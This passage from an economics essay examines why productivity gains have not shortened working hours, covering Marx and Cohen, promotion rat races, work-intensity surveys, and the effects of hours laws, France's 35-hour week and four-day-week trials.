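Before the pandemic, remote workers did about five fewer hours of paid work a week than on-site workers. By 2023–24, however, the gap had disappeared. This may reflect a change in who works remotely rather than employers demanding longer hours. Remote work used to attract people with caring duties, who may have wanted shorter hours anyway, and it now includes a much broader group.

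The saving is also smaller for the workforce as a whole. People worked entirely from home on about a fifth of weekday workdays in 2023–24, so saving 52 minutes on those days averages out to roughly 11 minutes per workday across all workers. Some of those working from home had already done so before the pandemic, so the gain since 2017–18 is even smaller.

The computer did not produce this gain by itself. Laptops, home internet and video calls were all available in 2017–18, but few employees worked from home then. The pandemic forced employers to try it on a large scale, and many then allowed it to continue. Employees could also keep this time more easily than time saved on a task. When software helps an employee finish a report sooner, her employer can assign another one, but the time she saves by not commuting was never part of her paid day.

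## Does competition turn productivity gains into more work?

Many writers argue that competition forces employers to fill the time their staff save with more work. This could happen because firms compete for customers, or because workers compete with each other for promotions, houses and college places for their children. Competition between firms limits what an employer can pay for an hour of work, but people could still work fewer hours if they accepted less pay per week. Competition between workers explains long hours better, though most of the direct evidence for it comes from well-paid professions such as law.

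### Marx on machines and the working day

Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that machinery gives factory owners new reasons to lengthen the working day, even though it reduces the labor needed for each product. An owner has to pay for a machine whether or not it is running. A machine run 16 hours a day for seven and a half years makes as much as one run eight hours a day for 15 years, but the owner recovers the money twice as fast. Owners want to recover it quickly because a better or cheaper model may make the machine nearly worthless before it wears out. Marx cites a cotton manufacturer who complained that a laborer who puts down his spade leaves eighteen pence of capital idle, while a worker who leaves the mill leaves £100,000 idle.

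The first owners to buy a machine have another reason to run it for long hours. They can make yarn more cheaply than their rivals but still sell it near the old price, so each extra hour is unusually profitable until their rivals buy the machine too. Marx also believed that profit comes only from workers' labor, so he thought an owner with fewer workers had to get more hours out of each one. Few economists now accept that theory, but his other reasons don't depend on it.

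These reasons explain long hours for machines better than long hours for people, since a mill can run for 16 hours with two shifts of eight. Marx's account of unemployment helps explain why people work long hours. He argued that machines put some people out of work, and that their willingness to take any job makes it risky for others to refuse long hours. The long hours of those with jobs then leave less work for the unemployed. Frase (2012), in *The Scourge of Overemployment*, quoted this argument when more than 15 percent of Americans were still underemployed after the recession. The evidence for it is weak, at least on effort. The economist Francis Green found that changes in job insecurity had not raised average effort in Britain in the 1990s.

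The history of working hours also gives Marx only limited support. Voth estimates that most of the increase in English working hours came before 1800, and his small samples show no increase in manufacturing hours, where machinery should have had the largest effect. For a century after 1870, the full-time week in industry shortened while factories added machines. Marx did expect the pressure for longer hours to be strongest when machines were new to an industry, and he knew that laws could limit the working day.

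He thought that once the law had done so, owners would try to get more work out of each hour by running machines faster and giving each worker more of them to look after. He quotes figures that Lord Ashley, a campaigner for shorter hours, gave Parliament in 1844. Power looms had gone from 60 picks (passes of the weft thread) a minute in 1819 to 140 in 1842, and a worker following a pair of spinning machines walked 8 miles a day in 1815 and 20 in 1832.

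Marx's best evidence comes from two cotton mills in Preston, whose owner, Robert Gardner, cut the working day from twelve hours to eleven in April 1844. Nothing else changed in the weaving department. Average weekly earnings there, which Marx treats as a measure of output, rose nearly 2 percent, from 10 shillings and 1½ pence to 10 shillings and 3½ pence, which means hourly earnings rose 11 percent. The comparison covers only a few months before and after the change, and the weavers may have worked harder because they wanted the experiment to succeed.

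Gardner's result, if correct, supports Marx's claim about intensity but undermines his argument about long days. Gardner got the same output without the twelfth hour and saved an hour's coal and gas, so that hour had been costing him money. Competition should have pushed other manufacturers to discover this. Instead, Marx reports, they insisted almost unanimously that their workers could not be any more attentive.

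### Would a firm that cut hours go out of business?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a more general version of the argument in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Higher productivity lets a society produce more with the same work or the same amount with less. Cohen claimed that capitalism tends to favor producing more, because a firm that reduces toil instead gives up the profit from extra sales and falls behind its rivals. Bertram (2024), in *G.A. Cohen on the output bias*, points out that in this argument the bias toward output comes more from the market than from private ownership. Worker-owned firms would also have to compete, and Cohen thought they would have much the same bias.

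Whether competition really punishes shorter hours depends on what happens to pay. Suppose a worker earns $800 for a 40-hour week in which she makes 40 units, and a new machine doubles her output per hour. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, her employer could do any of the following:

| | Hours | Weekly pay | Units | Labor cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hours and weekly pay | 40 | $800 | 80 | $10 |
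| Halve hours, keep weekly pay | 20 | $800 | 40 | $20 |
| Halve hours and weekly pay | 20 | $400 | 40 | $10 |

If rivals keep their hours and pay unchanged, competition pushes the price down toward $10. A firm that halves hours at full weekly pay will then lose money on everything it sells, as Cohen argued. But a firm that also halves weekly pay has the same costs as its rivals, and it can sell just as much by hiring twice as many people.

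Competition also benefits workers. If productivity doubles throughout the economy, competition between sellers lowers prices and competition between employers raises wages, until an hour's pay buys about twice as much as before. The worker who takes half the pay for a 20-hour week can then afford everything she used to buy. Competition between firms therefore lets her choose between more income and more free time, and which she takes depends partly on her preferences.

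Short hours do cost a firm more if each employee brings fixed costs, such as training or health insurance. Suppose these come to $100 a week per person. The labor cost of a unit is then $11.25 with a 40-hour week and $12.50 with a 20-hour week. To match its rivals, the firm with the 20-hour week would have to pay $17.50 an hour instead of $20. So competition can discourage short hours even when workers want them, but in this example it does so by cutting hourly pay 12.5 percent, which some workers would accept.

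Cohen rejected the objection that workers simply prefer income. He said few people would keep doing their jobs for free if they received enough money to live on, so they must dislike the toil. This is true, but people who dislike work may still prefer a higher income to shorter hours. The worker in the earlier example cut her week to 14 hours when she inherited a trust but kept working 40 when she got a raise instead, though she disliked work equally in both cases. Cohen also pointed out that advertisers constantly promote goods, while nobody spends comparable sums promoting free time. Bertram finds this part of the argument weak and puts more weight on governments, which encourage borrowing and consumer spending because a strong economy gives them power over other states.

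If competition between firms were the main cause of long hours, hours should be shorter where firms don't compete. Employees of monopolies work long hours too, but this is weak evidence against Cohen, because a monopoly's owners still want profit and it hires from the same labor market as everyone else. The Soviet Union is stronger evidence against him, because its planners could have chosen leisure without any firm going bankrupt. Cohen conceded that planned economies had in practice preferred output. Bertram attributes this to rivalry with the West. That may be right, but abolishing competition between firms was still not enough to turn productivity gains into leisure.

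A stronger objection is that hours have fallen a long way in market economies, and much further in some than in others. Bertram cites the economists Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park, who report that Germans worked 231 more hours a year than Americans in 1960 but 365 fewer in 1998. Firms in both countries competed throughout, often with each other. Competition may slow the decline in hours, but working hours can still differ widely between competitive economies.

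### The farm treadmill

In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a "treadmill" to explain why people who adopt a better technology often fail to keep the gains. Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $4.50 to grow, so a farmer who grows 10,000 bushels a year makes $5,000. A new machine cuts her costs to $3.50 a bushel. As one of the first to buy it, she makes $15,000. Then her neighbors buy it too, total production rises, and the price falls to $4. She is back to making $5,000, while a farmer who still uses the old method loses $5,000 a year and has to buy the machine or give up farming.

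Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agriculture, uses the same account of early windfalls and later price falls to explain how new farming methods spread. American experience fits this account reasonably well. Teigen, in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, writes that technology increased the supply of farm products faster than growth in population and incomes increased demand, so prices fell, which reduced farm incomes.

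The treadmill is about income, however, and implies little about how long anyone works. A farmer whose income is falling may work more hours to make up for it, or may sell the farm and find another job. When demand for food responds weakly to price, the rebound formula implies that total hours in farming fall. Many Americans did leave farming, and food became cheaper, so people, mostly outside farming, could work fewer hours and live as well as before. Cochrane's argument therefore explains why the user of a machine may get no free time from it, but not why everyone else would work more.

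### Two colleagues and one promotion

Competition between workers can keep hours long even when the employer doesn't require long hours. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same promotion, which is worth 20 to each. Working long hours means giving up free time that each values at 6. If both work the same hours, each has an even chance of getting the promotion, which is worth 10. If only one works long hours, that person gets it. The table gives Ana's result first, then Ben's.

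| | Ben works short hours | Ben works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works short hours | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| Ana works long hours | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

If Ben leaves early, Ana gets 14 by staying late and 10 by leaving. If Ben stays late, she gets 4 by staying and nothing by leaving. She does better by staying late in both cases, and so does Ben. So both stay late and get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had left early. Under these rules, two people will work long hours whenever the burden of staying late is less than half the value of the promotion.

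A contest like this can turn productivity gains into more work instead of free time. If new software lets Ana and Ben write a report in half the time, they could both leave at three o'clock. But if their boss promotes whoever writes more reports, the numbers in the table stay the same, and both will stay late. They could agree to go home, but each would then gain 4 by breaking the agreement. This may be why the consultants in Perlow and Porter's study at first resisted taking a free evening. They may have kept to it later because everyone on the team took one and they checked on each other every week.

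Competition doesn't necessarily make everyone work long hours. Suppose five colleagues want one promotion, which each values at 20, and each considers staying late as bad as losing 6. Three might stay late, each with a one-in-three chance of promotion, worth about 6.7. If a fourth joined them, each chance would be worth only 5, so the other two go home. Together, the three who stay give up the equivalent of 18 for a promotion worth 20.

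The game also leaves out the value of what the long hours produce. If the reports are worth more to clients than the lost evenings are to Ana and Ben, the extra work may be worthwhile overall, even though the two of them would rather not do it.

### The rat race in law firms

In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described a slightly different rat race, in which people work long hours to show that they are diligent. Suppose a firm wants to pay diligent employees $10,000 a year more but can identify them only by their hours. To a diligent person, working an extra hour every week feels like losing $500 a year, and to anyone else it feels like losing $1,000. If the diligent work five extra hours a week, the others will copy them, because they gain $10,000 for work that feels like a $5,000 loss. The others stop copying when the diligent work slightly more than ten extra hours, because the work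 then feels like losing more than $10,000. The diligent still come out almost $5,000 ahead, but they would be better off if the firm could recognize them without the extra hours.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for this pattern in large law firms. Partners share income, so each benefits when the others work hard. They therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are naturally inclined to work hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they look at how many hours an associate has billed to clients. Associates respond by billing more hours than would be efficient. Landers and colleagues found support for this in data they collected from two large firms, which is a narrow basis for claims about professional work in general.

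Long hours may also serve a more useful purpose by helping firms find talented workers. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) models firms in which nobody, including the associates themselves, knows at first which associates would make good partners. The more tasks associates do, the more of the talented ones the firm discovers. Partners are so valuable that it is worth giving every associate a heavy workload and dismissing those who aren't promoted. A planner who wanted to maximize the total benefit would do the same, so the hours in this model are not wasted.

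Barlevy and Neal support this with data on lawyers who had about ten years of experience in private firms. Those who left private practice, or gave up on becoming partners, cut their hours considerably, even though their hourly pay often rose. This is hard to explain if good hourly pay was their only reason for working long hours. But it fits a rat race about as well as it fits Barlevy and Neal's search for talent, since in both cases lawyers have less reason to stay late once partnership is out of reach. The data show that the chance of promotion lengthens hours, but not how much of the extra work is wasted.

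Surveys conflict on whether lawyers want shorter hours. In a poll by ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84 percent of associates said they would accept less pay for a lower billing requirement, but the magazine called the poll unscientific. ABA Journal's *Would millennial lawyers trade pay for better work-life balance?* reports a survey in which only 23 percent of younger lawyers would make that trade. The first poll probably attracted unhappy lawyers. Lawyers' answers may also depend on whether they imagine cutting only their own hours or everyone's. Ana would refuse to go home early alone but would gladly go if Ben had to go too.

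### Do most workers want shorter hours?

Outside the professions, many people seem to want more paid hours. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023) used administrative records from Washington State to study which jobs people chose when they switched voluntarily. These choices suggest that workers aged roughly 25 to 54 would work another hour for only 50 to 60 percent of their hourly wage, and so would gladly work longer at their full wage. Lachowska and colleagues estimate that workers' actual hours differ from their ideal hours by about 15 percent on average, and that the mismatch is worst for low-paid workers.

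This is direct evidence for the objection that workers prefer income. It doesn't fit a general rat race in which most people work more than they want, but it is compatible with a rat race at the top of the pay scale. In the theoretical paper *Do Labor Markets Provide Enough Short Hour Jobs?* (1991), Rebitzer and Taylor argue that employers treat a request for short hours as a sign that someone won't respond well to incentives. Workers then hide their wish for a shorter week, and the market offers too few short-hour jobs. They expect this mainly in high-wage work.

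But records of individual choices can't fully answer the question, because they show what each person prefers while everyone else's hours stay the same. Someone who wants more shifts to outbid other tenants for a flat might also vote for a rule that limits everyone's hours.

### Jobs that pay more for the last hour

Some employers pay well for long hours because a part-time substitute would be less useful. The economist Claudia Goldin argued in 2014 that this happens in jobs that require constant contact with clients and colleagues, such as those in law firms. If a client calls about a merger at eight in the evening, a lawyer who has followed the case all day is worth much more than one who has to read the file first.

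Suppose such a lawyer earns $60 an hour if she works 40 hours a week and $80 an hour if she works 60, so her weekly pay is $2,400 or $4,800. Moving to the shorter week costs her $120 for each hour of free time, twice her hourly wage at 40 hours. The substitution effect is therefore much stronger than at a constant hourly wage, and she may work 60 hours even if nobody is competing for her job.

The higher pay may partly reflect who works long hours. Barlevy and Neal describe a model by the economist Dora Gicheva, in which people who care less about leisure work more when they are young and then get more promotions and faster raises. If so, comparing the pay of people who work long and short weeks would exaggerate how much a given person gains by working longer hours.

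Long workweeks became more common among the highest earners. The economists Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that, after 1980, the number of American men working more than 49 hours a week rose by 80 percent in the top fifth of earners and fell by half in the bottom fifth. A growing premium for long hours or fiercer competition for promotion could explain the rise at the top, and the two may reinforce each other. In the game above, raising the value of the promotion from 20 to 30 makes long hours worthwhile at any cost up to 15.

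### Rivalry between households

People may also work longer because of what their neighbors can afford. A house in the best school district is a positional good, which people value for how it compares with what others have. Suppose 200 families want the 100 houses there. If they all work 10 percent longer to bid more, prices rise and the same 100 families move in. The extra work produces something for customers, and the sellers get more money, but none of the 200 families has a better chance of getting a house.

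Bowles and Park tested a related idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen, that people try to copy the spending of those richer than themselves. If he was right, people should work longer where incomes are more unequal, and Bowles and Park found that they do. In *Getting Out of the Rat Race*, Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck (2022) ask why hours in rich countries stopped falling much after the early 1980s and why they differ so widely.

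The link between inequality and hours doesn't show that people are copying the rich. Inequality also raises the reward for a promotion, which would lengthen hours even if nobody cared what richer people bought. Strong unions may reduce both inequality and working time. Huberman and Minns listed both labor movements and lower inequality among the reasons for Europe's shorter week. To isolate copying, researchers would need to find people whose neighbors became richer while their own pay and prospects stayed the same.

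Competition over children's education mostly takes up unpaid time. According to Route Fifty's *Three Theories for Why You Have No Time*, American parents, particularly college-educated ones, have since the 1980s nearly doubled the time they spend raising, teaching and driving their children. Ramey and her husband, the economist Garey Ramey, call this the "rug rat race". In the past, she says, the last places at good colleges went to students whose parents had no degree, so the children of graduates could get in fairly easily. Now many more children of graduates compete for limited places, and their parents respond with more tutoring, sports and music lessons.

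A parent's incentives resemble Ana's. Extra preparation helps one child get ahead, but if every child has it, the same number get into university. Household technology can also save time this way without adding leisure, since an hour no longer spent cooking can go to driving a child to practice. The Rameys compared the United States with Canada, where competition for university places is weaker, and found no similar increase in child care there. This makes their explanation more convincing, but two countries can differ in many other ways. Some parents may also spend more time with their children because they enjoy it or can afford to.

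### Has work become more intense?

Competition could also make people work harder each hour without lengthening the week. Work intensity is difficult to measure because it has no natural unit, so researchers ask people about their jobs. The British Skills and Employment Surveys have done this since 1992. In *Working still harder*, Green, Felstead and colleagues (2022) combined answers about how often people worked at very high speed, how often they had tight deadlines, and whether their job required them to work very hard. The resulting index rose by a fifth of a standard deviation between 2001 and 2017, about enough to move someone from the middle of the 2001 distribution to above 58 percent of workers. Intensity rose in most industries and almost all occupations, and fell in none.

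To find out why, Green and colleagues grouped workers by occupation and industry and followed each group over time. This removes permanent differences between groups (nursing may always be more hectic than bookkeeping, for example). Intensity rose more in groups whose use of computers became more complex, and this accounted for 32 percent of the overall increase. Teamwork accounted for 6 percent. More repetitive tasks, a greater need to learn new things and growth in self-employment each accounted for about 5 percent. Nearly half of the increase remained unexplained.

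Green and colleagues call such technology "effort-biased" and suggest that it works in two ways. Software can close the gaps between tasks, so people willing to work harder can produce and earn more. It can also help managers monitor staff and demand more of them. The surveys don't separate these explanations well. They also rely on people's own descriptions of their jobs, and something else may have changed both the use of computers and the pace of work.

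The same study provides a rare direct test of competition. Workers who said their employer faced very high competition scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on work intensity than those who said it faced very little. But the average level of competition that workers reported hardly changed between 2001 and 2017, so it can't explain much of the rise in intensity. When Green and colleagues followed the same groups over time, the link between competition and intensity was no longer statistically significant. They favor the explanation that employers gained power over workers and used technology to raise the pace of work. They acknowledge that they have no formal evidence for this, and union recognition was not significant in the comparison over time either.

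If rivalry between workers were making work more intense, more people should be putting in effort beyond what their jobs require. But in *Work Intensity in Britain*, Green, Felstead and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2017 the share of private-sector workers who put in a lot of extra effort fell, while the intensity that jobs required kept rising. Perhaps people with more demanding jobs had less energy to spare, but the pattern looks more like pressure from employers than a race for promotion.

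More recent data complicate any explanation based on technology. In *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?*, Green, Davies and colleagues analyzed the 2024 survey and found that work intensity fell back to its 2006 level after 2017. The share of men who worked at high speed at least three quarters of the time rose from 21 percent in 1992 to 44 percent in 2017, then fell to 37 percent in 2024. Only about a third of the people selected for the 2024 survey took part, so some of the fall may reflect who answered.

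Computers did not become less important over those years. WISERD's *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table* reports that 78 percent of workers considered them essential or very important in 2024, compared with 45 percent in 1997. Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that 20 percent of workers already used software that incorporated AI. So the spread of computers does not always raise the pace of work, even if it did before 2017. Unions became more common in workplaces and gained influence over pay between 2017 and 2024, which fits the explanation based on employers' power. But the pandemic also changed where and how people worked, and nobody has yet separated these causes.

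In the European Union, long working weeks have become much rarer while the pace of work has changed little. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that the share of workers who worked 48 or more hours a week fell from 20 percent in 2005 to 11 percent in 2024. The share who used their free time to meet work demands fell from 31 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2024. Work became slightly more intense over the last three surveys, with conditions worsening for women and improving for men. Employers may have offset some of the lost hours by raising the pace, as Marx expected. But European firms presumably faced at least as much competition in 2024 as in 2005, and it did not stop them from cutting the longest weeks.

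## What has shortened working hours when they did fall?

Rising wages probably explain most of the fall in American hours before the Great Depression. Laws and union agreements explain more of the later declines, especially those due to longer holidays in postwar Europe. These causes are hard to separate because unions win more and parliaments pass stricter laws when workers are already well paid and hard to replace.

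### The ten-hour and eight-hour movements

Philadelphia carpenters struck for a ten-hour day in 1791 and lost. In the 1840s, workers in the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, who averaged about 74 hours a week, petitioned their state legislature for a limit. It refused, but New Hampshire and Pennsylvania declared ten hours the legal working day in 1847 and 1848. Both laws changed little because they let employers and workers agree to longer hours by contract. After the Civil War, eight states passed eight-hour laws with the same loophole. According to Whaples, Massachusetts passed the first enforceable ten-hour law in the United States in 1874, and it covered only women.

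The manufacturing week shrank from about 69 hours in 1830 to 61 in 1880, even though hardly any American worker had effective legal protection against long hours. The strikes of May 1886 also shortened the week for an estimated 200,000 industrial workers, and the carpenters' strikes of 1890 won the eight-hour day for nearly 100,000.

The 1886 campaign still failed overall, partly because workers disagreed about pay. Some wanted eight hours' work for ten hours' pay, while others would accept eight hours' pay. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, a large union, thought poorly paid workers would want a shorter day only if they kept the same pay, and that employers would not or could not agree to that.

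### The drop around 1919

The average week in American manufacturing fell from about 57 hours in 1909 to 51 in 1919. In *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919*, Whaples (1990) compared changes in hours across 274 cities and 118 industries to explain the drop. He attributes about half of it to the wartime boom, when pay after inflation grew by over 18 percent in five years. The loss of immigrants willing to work long hours explains a fifth, and stronger unions explain a seventh. New laws, the electrification of factories and everything else account for the remaining sixth or so.

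The first of these figures reflects more than the income effect. In 1919, cities with 1 percent higher wages had workweeks that were only 0.05 to 0.13 percent shorter. At that rate, an 18 percent raise would shorten the week by 1 or 2 percent, but the week shrank by almost 8 percent between 1914 and 1919. The boom probably also shortened hours by making labor scarce. Workers who could easily find another job had more power to demand shorter hours, and the federal board that settled wartime labor disputes almost always sided with them on the eight-hour day.

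In the steel industry, the causes combined. Blast furnace workers, who typically worked 84 hours a week, joined a strike in 1919 and lost. Four years later US Steel cut its shifts from twelve hours to eight. President Harding had pressed the company for the change, and new restrictions on immigration had also reduced the supply of men who would accept a twelve-hour shift.

Laws limiting working hours covered only about 12 percent of American employees in 1920. Yet in Huberman and Minns's figures, the American full-time week fell by ten hours between 1913 and 1929, about as much as in Britain and Germany. Hours could therefore fall substantially without a general hours law, although legislation may help explain why the French week fell by fourteen hours.

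### The forty-hour law

About half of American employers had shortened hours by 1932, mostly to share out what little work there was. In 1933 the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a thirty-hour week. President Roosevelt first supported the bill and then backed away, partly because it would have banned imports made by people who worked longer. Congress eventually passed the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a minimum wage and allowed weeks longer than forty hours, but required employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for the extra hours.

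An employer can sometimes cancel out an overtime pay rule by lowering the basic wage. Suppose a man earns 50 cents an hour for 48 hours, or $24 a week. If the rule raises his pay to 75 cents an hour for the last eight hours, he should get $26. But if his employer lowers the basic rate to about 46 cents, the same 48 hours cost $24 again, and neither side has a reason to change the schedule. The employer can't do this if the man already earns the minimum wage.

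Costa (1998), in *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, tested the law's effect on hours by comparing wholesale trade, which it covered, with retail trade, which it did not. Each 5 percent cut in the standard week reduced the share of people working more than 40 hours by at least 18 percent. Employers adjusted basic pay, but not by enough to cancel the effect. In the low-wage South, where the minimum wage limited these adjustments, the share fell by 23 percent among men and 43 percent among women, according to the version Costa published in 2000. The shorter hours did not lead to more jobs.

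The Depression had already cut the manufacturing week to about 34 hours by 1934 in one data series, so the Act did not cause the big drop of the 1930s. But it may have kept hours from returning to their 1929 level of 48. After a wartime peak of about 44, hours settled near 40, where the overtime premium began. Boston College's *Pruning the workweek* puts the average for American full-time workers at around 42 hours today.

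### European holidays and the dispute over taxes

Between 1950 and 1979, annual hours per employee fell by 22 percent in a group of twelve Western European countries and by 11 percent in the United States. Longer holidays were a large part of the difference. *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe* (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2006) reports that full-time employees had 7.8 weeks of holidays and vacation a year in Germany and 3.9 in the United States. American law guaranteed no paid leave, while German law guaranteed 20 days, which collective agreements raised to about 29.

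Holidays explain only part of the gap. By the early 2000s, Americans of working age, including those without jobs, averaged 25.1 hours of paid work a week, compared with 18.7 in Germany, 18.0 in France and 16.7 in Italy. Fewer weeks of work a year accounted for 44 percent of the gap with Germany and 39 percent of the gap with France. Low employment, especially among women, accounted for more than half of the gap with Italy.

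Prescott (2004) argued in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* that taxes caused the difference in working hours. He noted that Western Europeans had worked more than Americans in the early 1970s. In a newspaper version, *Why Do Americans Work More Than Europeans?*, he wrote that marginal tax rates, the share of an extra dollar of pay that goes to tax, explain "virtually all" of the difference.

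A tax on pay acts like a wage cut, so with the standard preferences it would by itself leave hours unchanged. Prescott's argument works if the government gives the money back, as benefits or as services that people would otherwise have bought. People are then no poorer on average, so only the substitution effect remains. Take the worker who chose a 40-hour week, and suppose a tax at rate $\tau$ comes back to everyone in equal payments. Her weekly hours become

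$$h = \frac{112}{2.8 + 1.8\,\tau/(1-\tau)}.$$

At a tax rate of 40 percent she works 28 hours, and at 60 percent about 20. If the government wasted the revenue, she would work 40 hours at either rate.

Alesina and colleagues object that people do not respond to taxes this strongly. They knew of no study of men within one country that found a response close to the one Prescott assumed. Studies of women find responses closer to his, so taxes may well explain part of Italy's low female employment. People might also respond more to a tax that affects everyone, since a day off is worth more when friends and family are free too. But Alesina and colleagues estimate that this could at most double the response.

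Alesina and colleagues think unions and labor regulation are the main causes of shorter working hours. When unemployment rose in the 1970s, European unions demanded shorter hours under slogans such as "work less, work all". This made sense for a union in a shrinking industry that wanted to keep its members in work, even if it did little for employment nationally. When Alesina and colleagues followed countries over time and accounted for unions or regulation, the link between taxes and hours disappeared. Gethin and Saez later found the same in a much larger set of countries.

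This evidence favors unions and regulation as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Countries with strong unions also tend to have high taxes and generous pensions, so the effects of each are hard to separate statistically. Alesina and colleagues also calculate that legally required holidays account for 80 percent of the gap in weeks worked and 30 percent of the total gap in hours. But this calculation doesn't show how much the laws themselves reduced hours. Europeans might have taken much of this time off anyway, since many collective agreements give them more than the legal minimum.

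### What happened when France cut the week to 35 hours

The best evidence on what a law does by itself comes from reforms that reached some firms before others. In 2000 France cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 for firms with at least 20 workers, with smaller firms to follow in 2002. Workers were supposed to keep their weekly pay, which meant 11.4 percent more per hour. The government hoped to reduce unemployment by sharing out the work. If the total hours of work stayed the same, a firm with 100 workers would need about 11 more.

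Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, compared firms that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with firms that had 10 to 18. The average week in the larger firms fell by about two hours relative to the smaller ones, not four, partly because some large firms had not switched by 2001 and some small ones had switched early. France also cut payroll taxes on low wages for firms that adopted the shorter week, and Carry and colleagues estimated the effects with and without these cuts:

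| | Shorter week alone | Shorter week with tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −4% | no change |
| Total hours | −9.5% | −6% |
| Value added | −1.6% | −1% |

The law gave people more time off but did not spread the work among more people. Without the tax cuts, less skilled workers would have lost jobs, and each job saved cost the government 63 percent of a year's wage. Hourly pay for existing full-time staff rose by only about 4 percent relative to the smaller firms, so workers seem to have paid for part of their extra time off with smaller raises.

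Output fell much less than hours, so output per hour rose by about 5 percent. Carry and colleagues attribute part of this to a 2 percent gain in the productivity of labor and equipment together. That gain could have come from better organization or from a faster pace of work, and company accounts do not show which. The comparison also stops in 2001, because the smaller firms then had to comply too.

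Earlier studies had similar findings on employment. Estevão and Sá (2008) also compared large and small French firms and found no effect on total employment, though more people changed jobs as firms let go of workers who had become expensive. Chemin and Wasmer compared Alsace-Moselle, a region that applied the 35-hour rule less strictly, with the rest of France and found no significant difference in employment (*Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*).

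France is not unusual. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, studied five national reforms in Europe between 1995 and 2007. In the industries most affected, hours fell and hourly wages rose, but employment did not increase. A review by Hanbury and colleagues (2023), *Working less for more*, finds small positive effects on employment. Either way, shorter hours look like a poor way to reduce unemployment, although they may still be worth having for the free time.

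### Four-day-week trials

In most current trials of a four-day week, staff work 80 percent of their old hours for full pay and promise to get as much done as before. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this arrangement from part-time work, which reduces pay, and from compressed schedules, which fit the same hours into fewer days.

The largest study of the four-day week, by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that it followed 2,896 people at 141 companies in six countries. Each company spent about eight weeks reorganizing, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings. Employees answered questions about their well-being shortly before the shorter week began and again six months into it.

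At the companies that tried a four-day week, burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. None of this happened at the comparison companies. The gains were largest among people who cut their week by eight hours or more, and they persisted after a year. Employees also slept better, felt less tired and rated their ability to work more highly, which seemed to account for much of the improvement. More than 90 percent of the companies kept the four-day week after the trial.

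The average week fell from 39 hours to just over 34, a drop of less than a full working day, according to The Fiji Times' *'How we think about the future'*. Staff would have had to get about 14 percent more done per hour to produce as much as before, but the study did not measure whether they did.

The main problem with the trials is that the companies volunteered. Managers who expect a four-day week to fail don't sign up for one, so the trials probably attract firms with many pointless meetings to cut. The comparison group only partly solves this. In Cara's *New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week*, the researchers say it consisted of 12 companies that had shown interest but did not take part. All of them were American, and New Atlas notes that they leaned toward nonprofits and social services. Employees who hoped to keep their extra day off also had a reason to give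 favorable answers. Batut and colleagues warn in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that voluntary trials may not settle how shorter hours affect firms in general.

Other trials have similar limits. The review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* describes an Icelandic trial in which about 2,500 public employees went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36, with 354 others as a comparison group. Those whose hours were cut reported less stress and a better balance between work and family. A British trial in 2022 had about 2,900 workers at 61 companies but no comparison group, and only 1,682 people answered the final survey.

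These trials are good evidence that people like having more time off at the same pay and that some firms can afford to offer it, but they do not show that most firms could. Schor herself expects the change to be harder for manufacturers that face foreign competition and for firms that already run efficiently.

### Why a law can do what one firm cannot

A rule that everyone must leave work at five would solve the problem facing Ana and Ben, the two colleagues competing for a promotion, because neither could get ahead by staying late. A firm could impose such a rule on its own staff, but it can't stop its employees from competing with people elsewhere for houses and school places.

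A single firm's shorter day can be reversed, as happened at the cereal maker Kellogg's. It introduced a six-hour day during the Depression, and in 1946, after the war, large majorities of both women and men voted to return to it. By 1957 most departments had switched to eight hours, and the last gave up the six-hour day in 1985. Workers said in interviews that they wanted money for consumer goods and needed to keep up with the neighbors. A legal limit on hours would have made those who simply preferred more income worse off, but it could have eased the rivalry between neighbors. Management also pushed for longer shifts, because it now paid fixed costs such as health insurance for each employee.

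A shared schedule also makes free time better. Someone with Saturday off can't spend it with friends who are at work. Alesina and colleagues found that people were slightly happier in countries with more legally required vacation, although they warn against basing policy on this result. Estevão and Sá found signs in French survey answers that women, but not men, benefited from everyone moving to a shorter week together.

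National limits on working hours don't bind foreign competitors. *Working Hours of the World Unite?* finds a "race to the bottom" in hours between 1870 and 1900 in industries such as textiles, where countries competed to sell the same goods. The thirty-hour bill of 1933 included an import ban because of foreign competition. A country can still choose shorter hours and accept lower incomes if exchange rates or wages adjust, but its exporters may lose business until that happens.

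Hours laws also fail to protect many workers. The American Act of 1938 covered only people engaged in interstate commerce or in producing goods for it, and *Economic Coverage of the Fair Labor Standards Act* (1944) describes many further exemptions. Many salaried managers and professionals in the United States still have no right to overtime pay, so employers can have them work longer without paying them more. Competition for promotion also seems to be fiercest in these jobs. In countries where many people work informally, without a contract or a payroll record, hours laws are hard to enforce.

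### Current proposals

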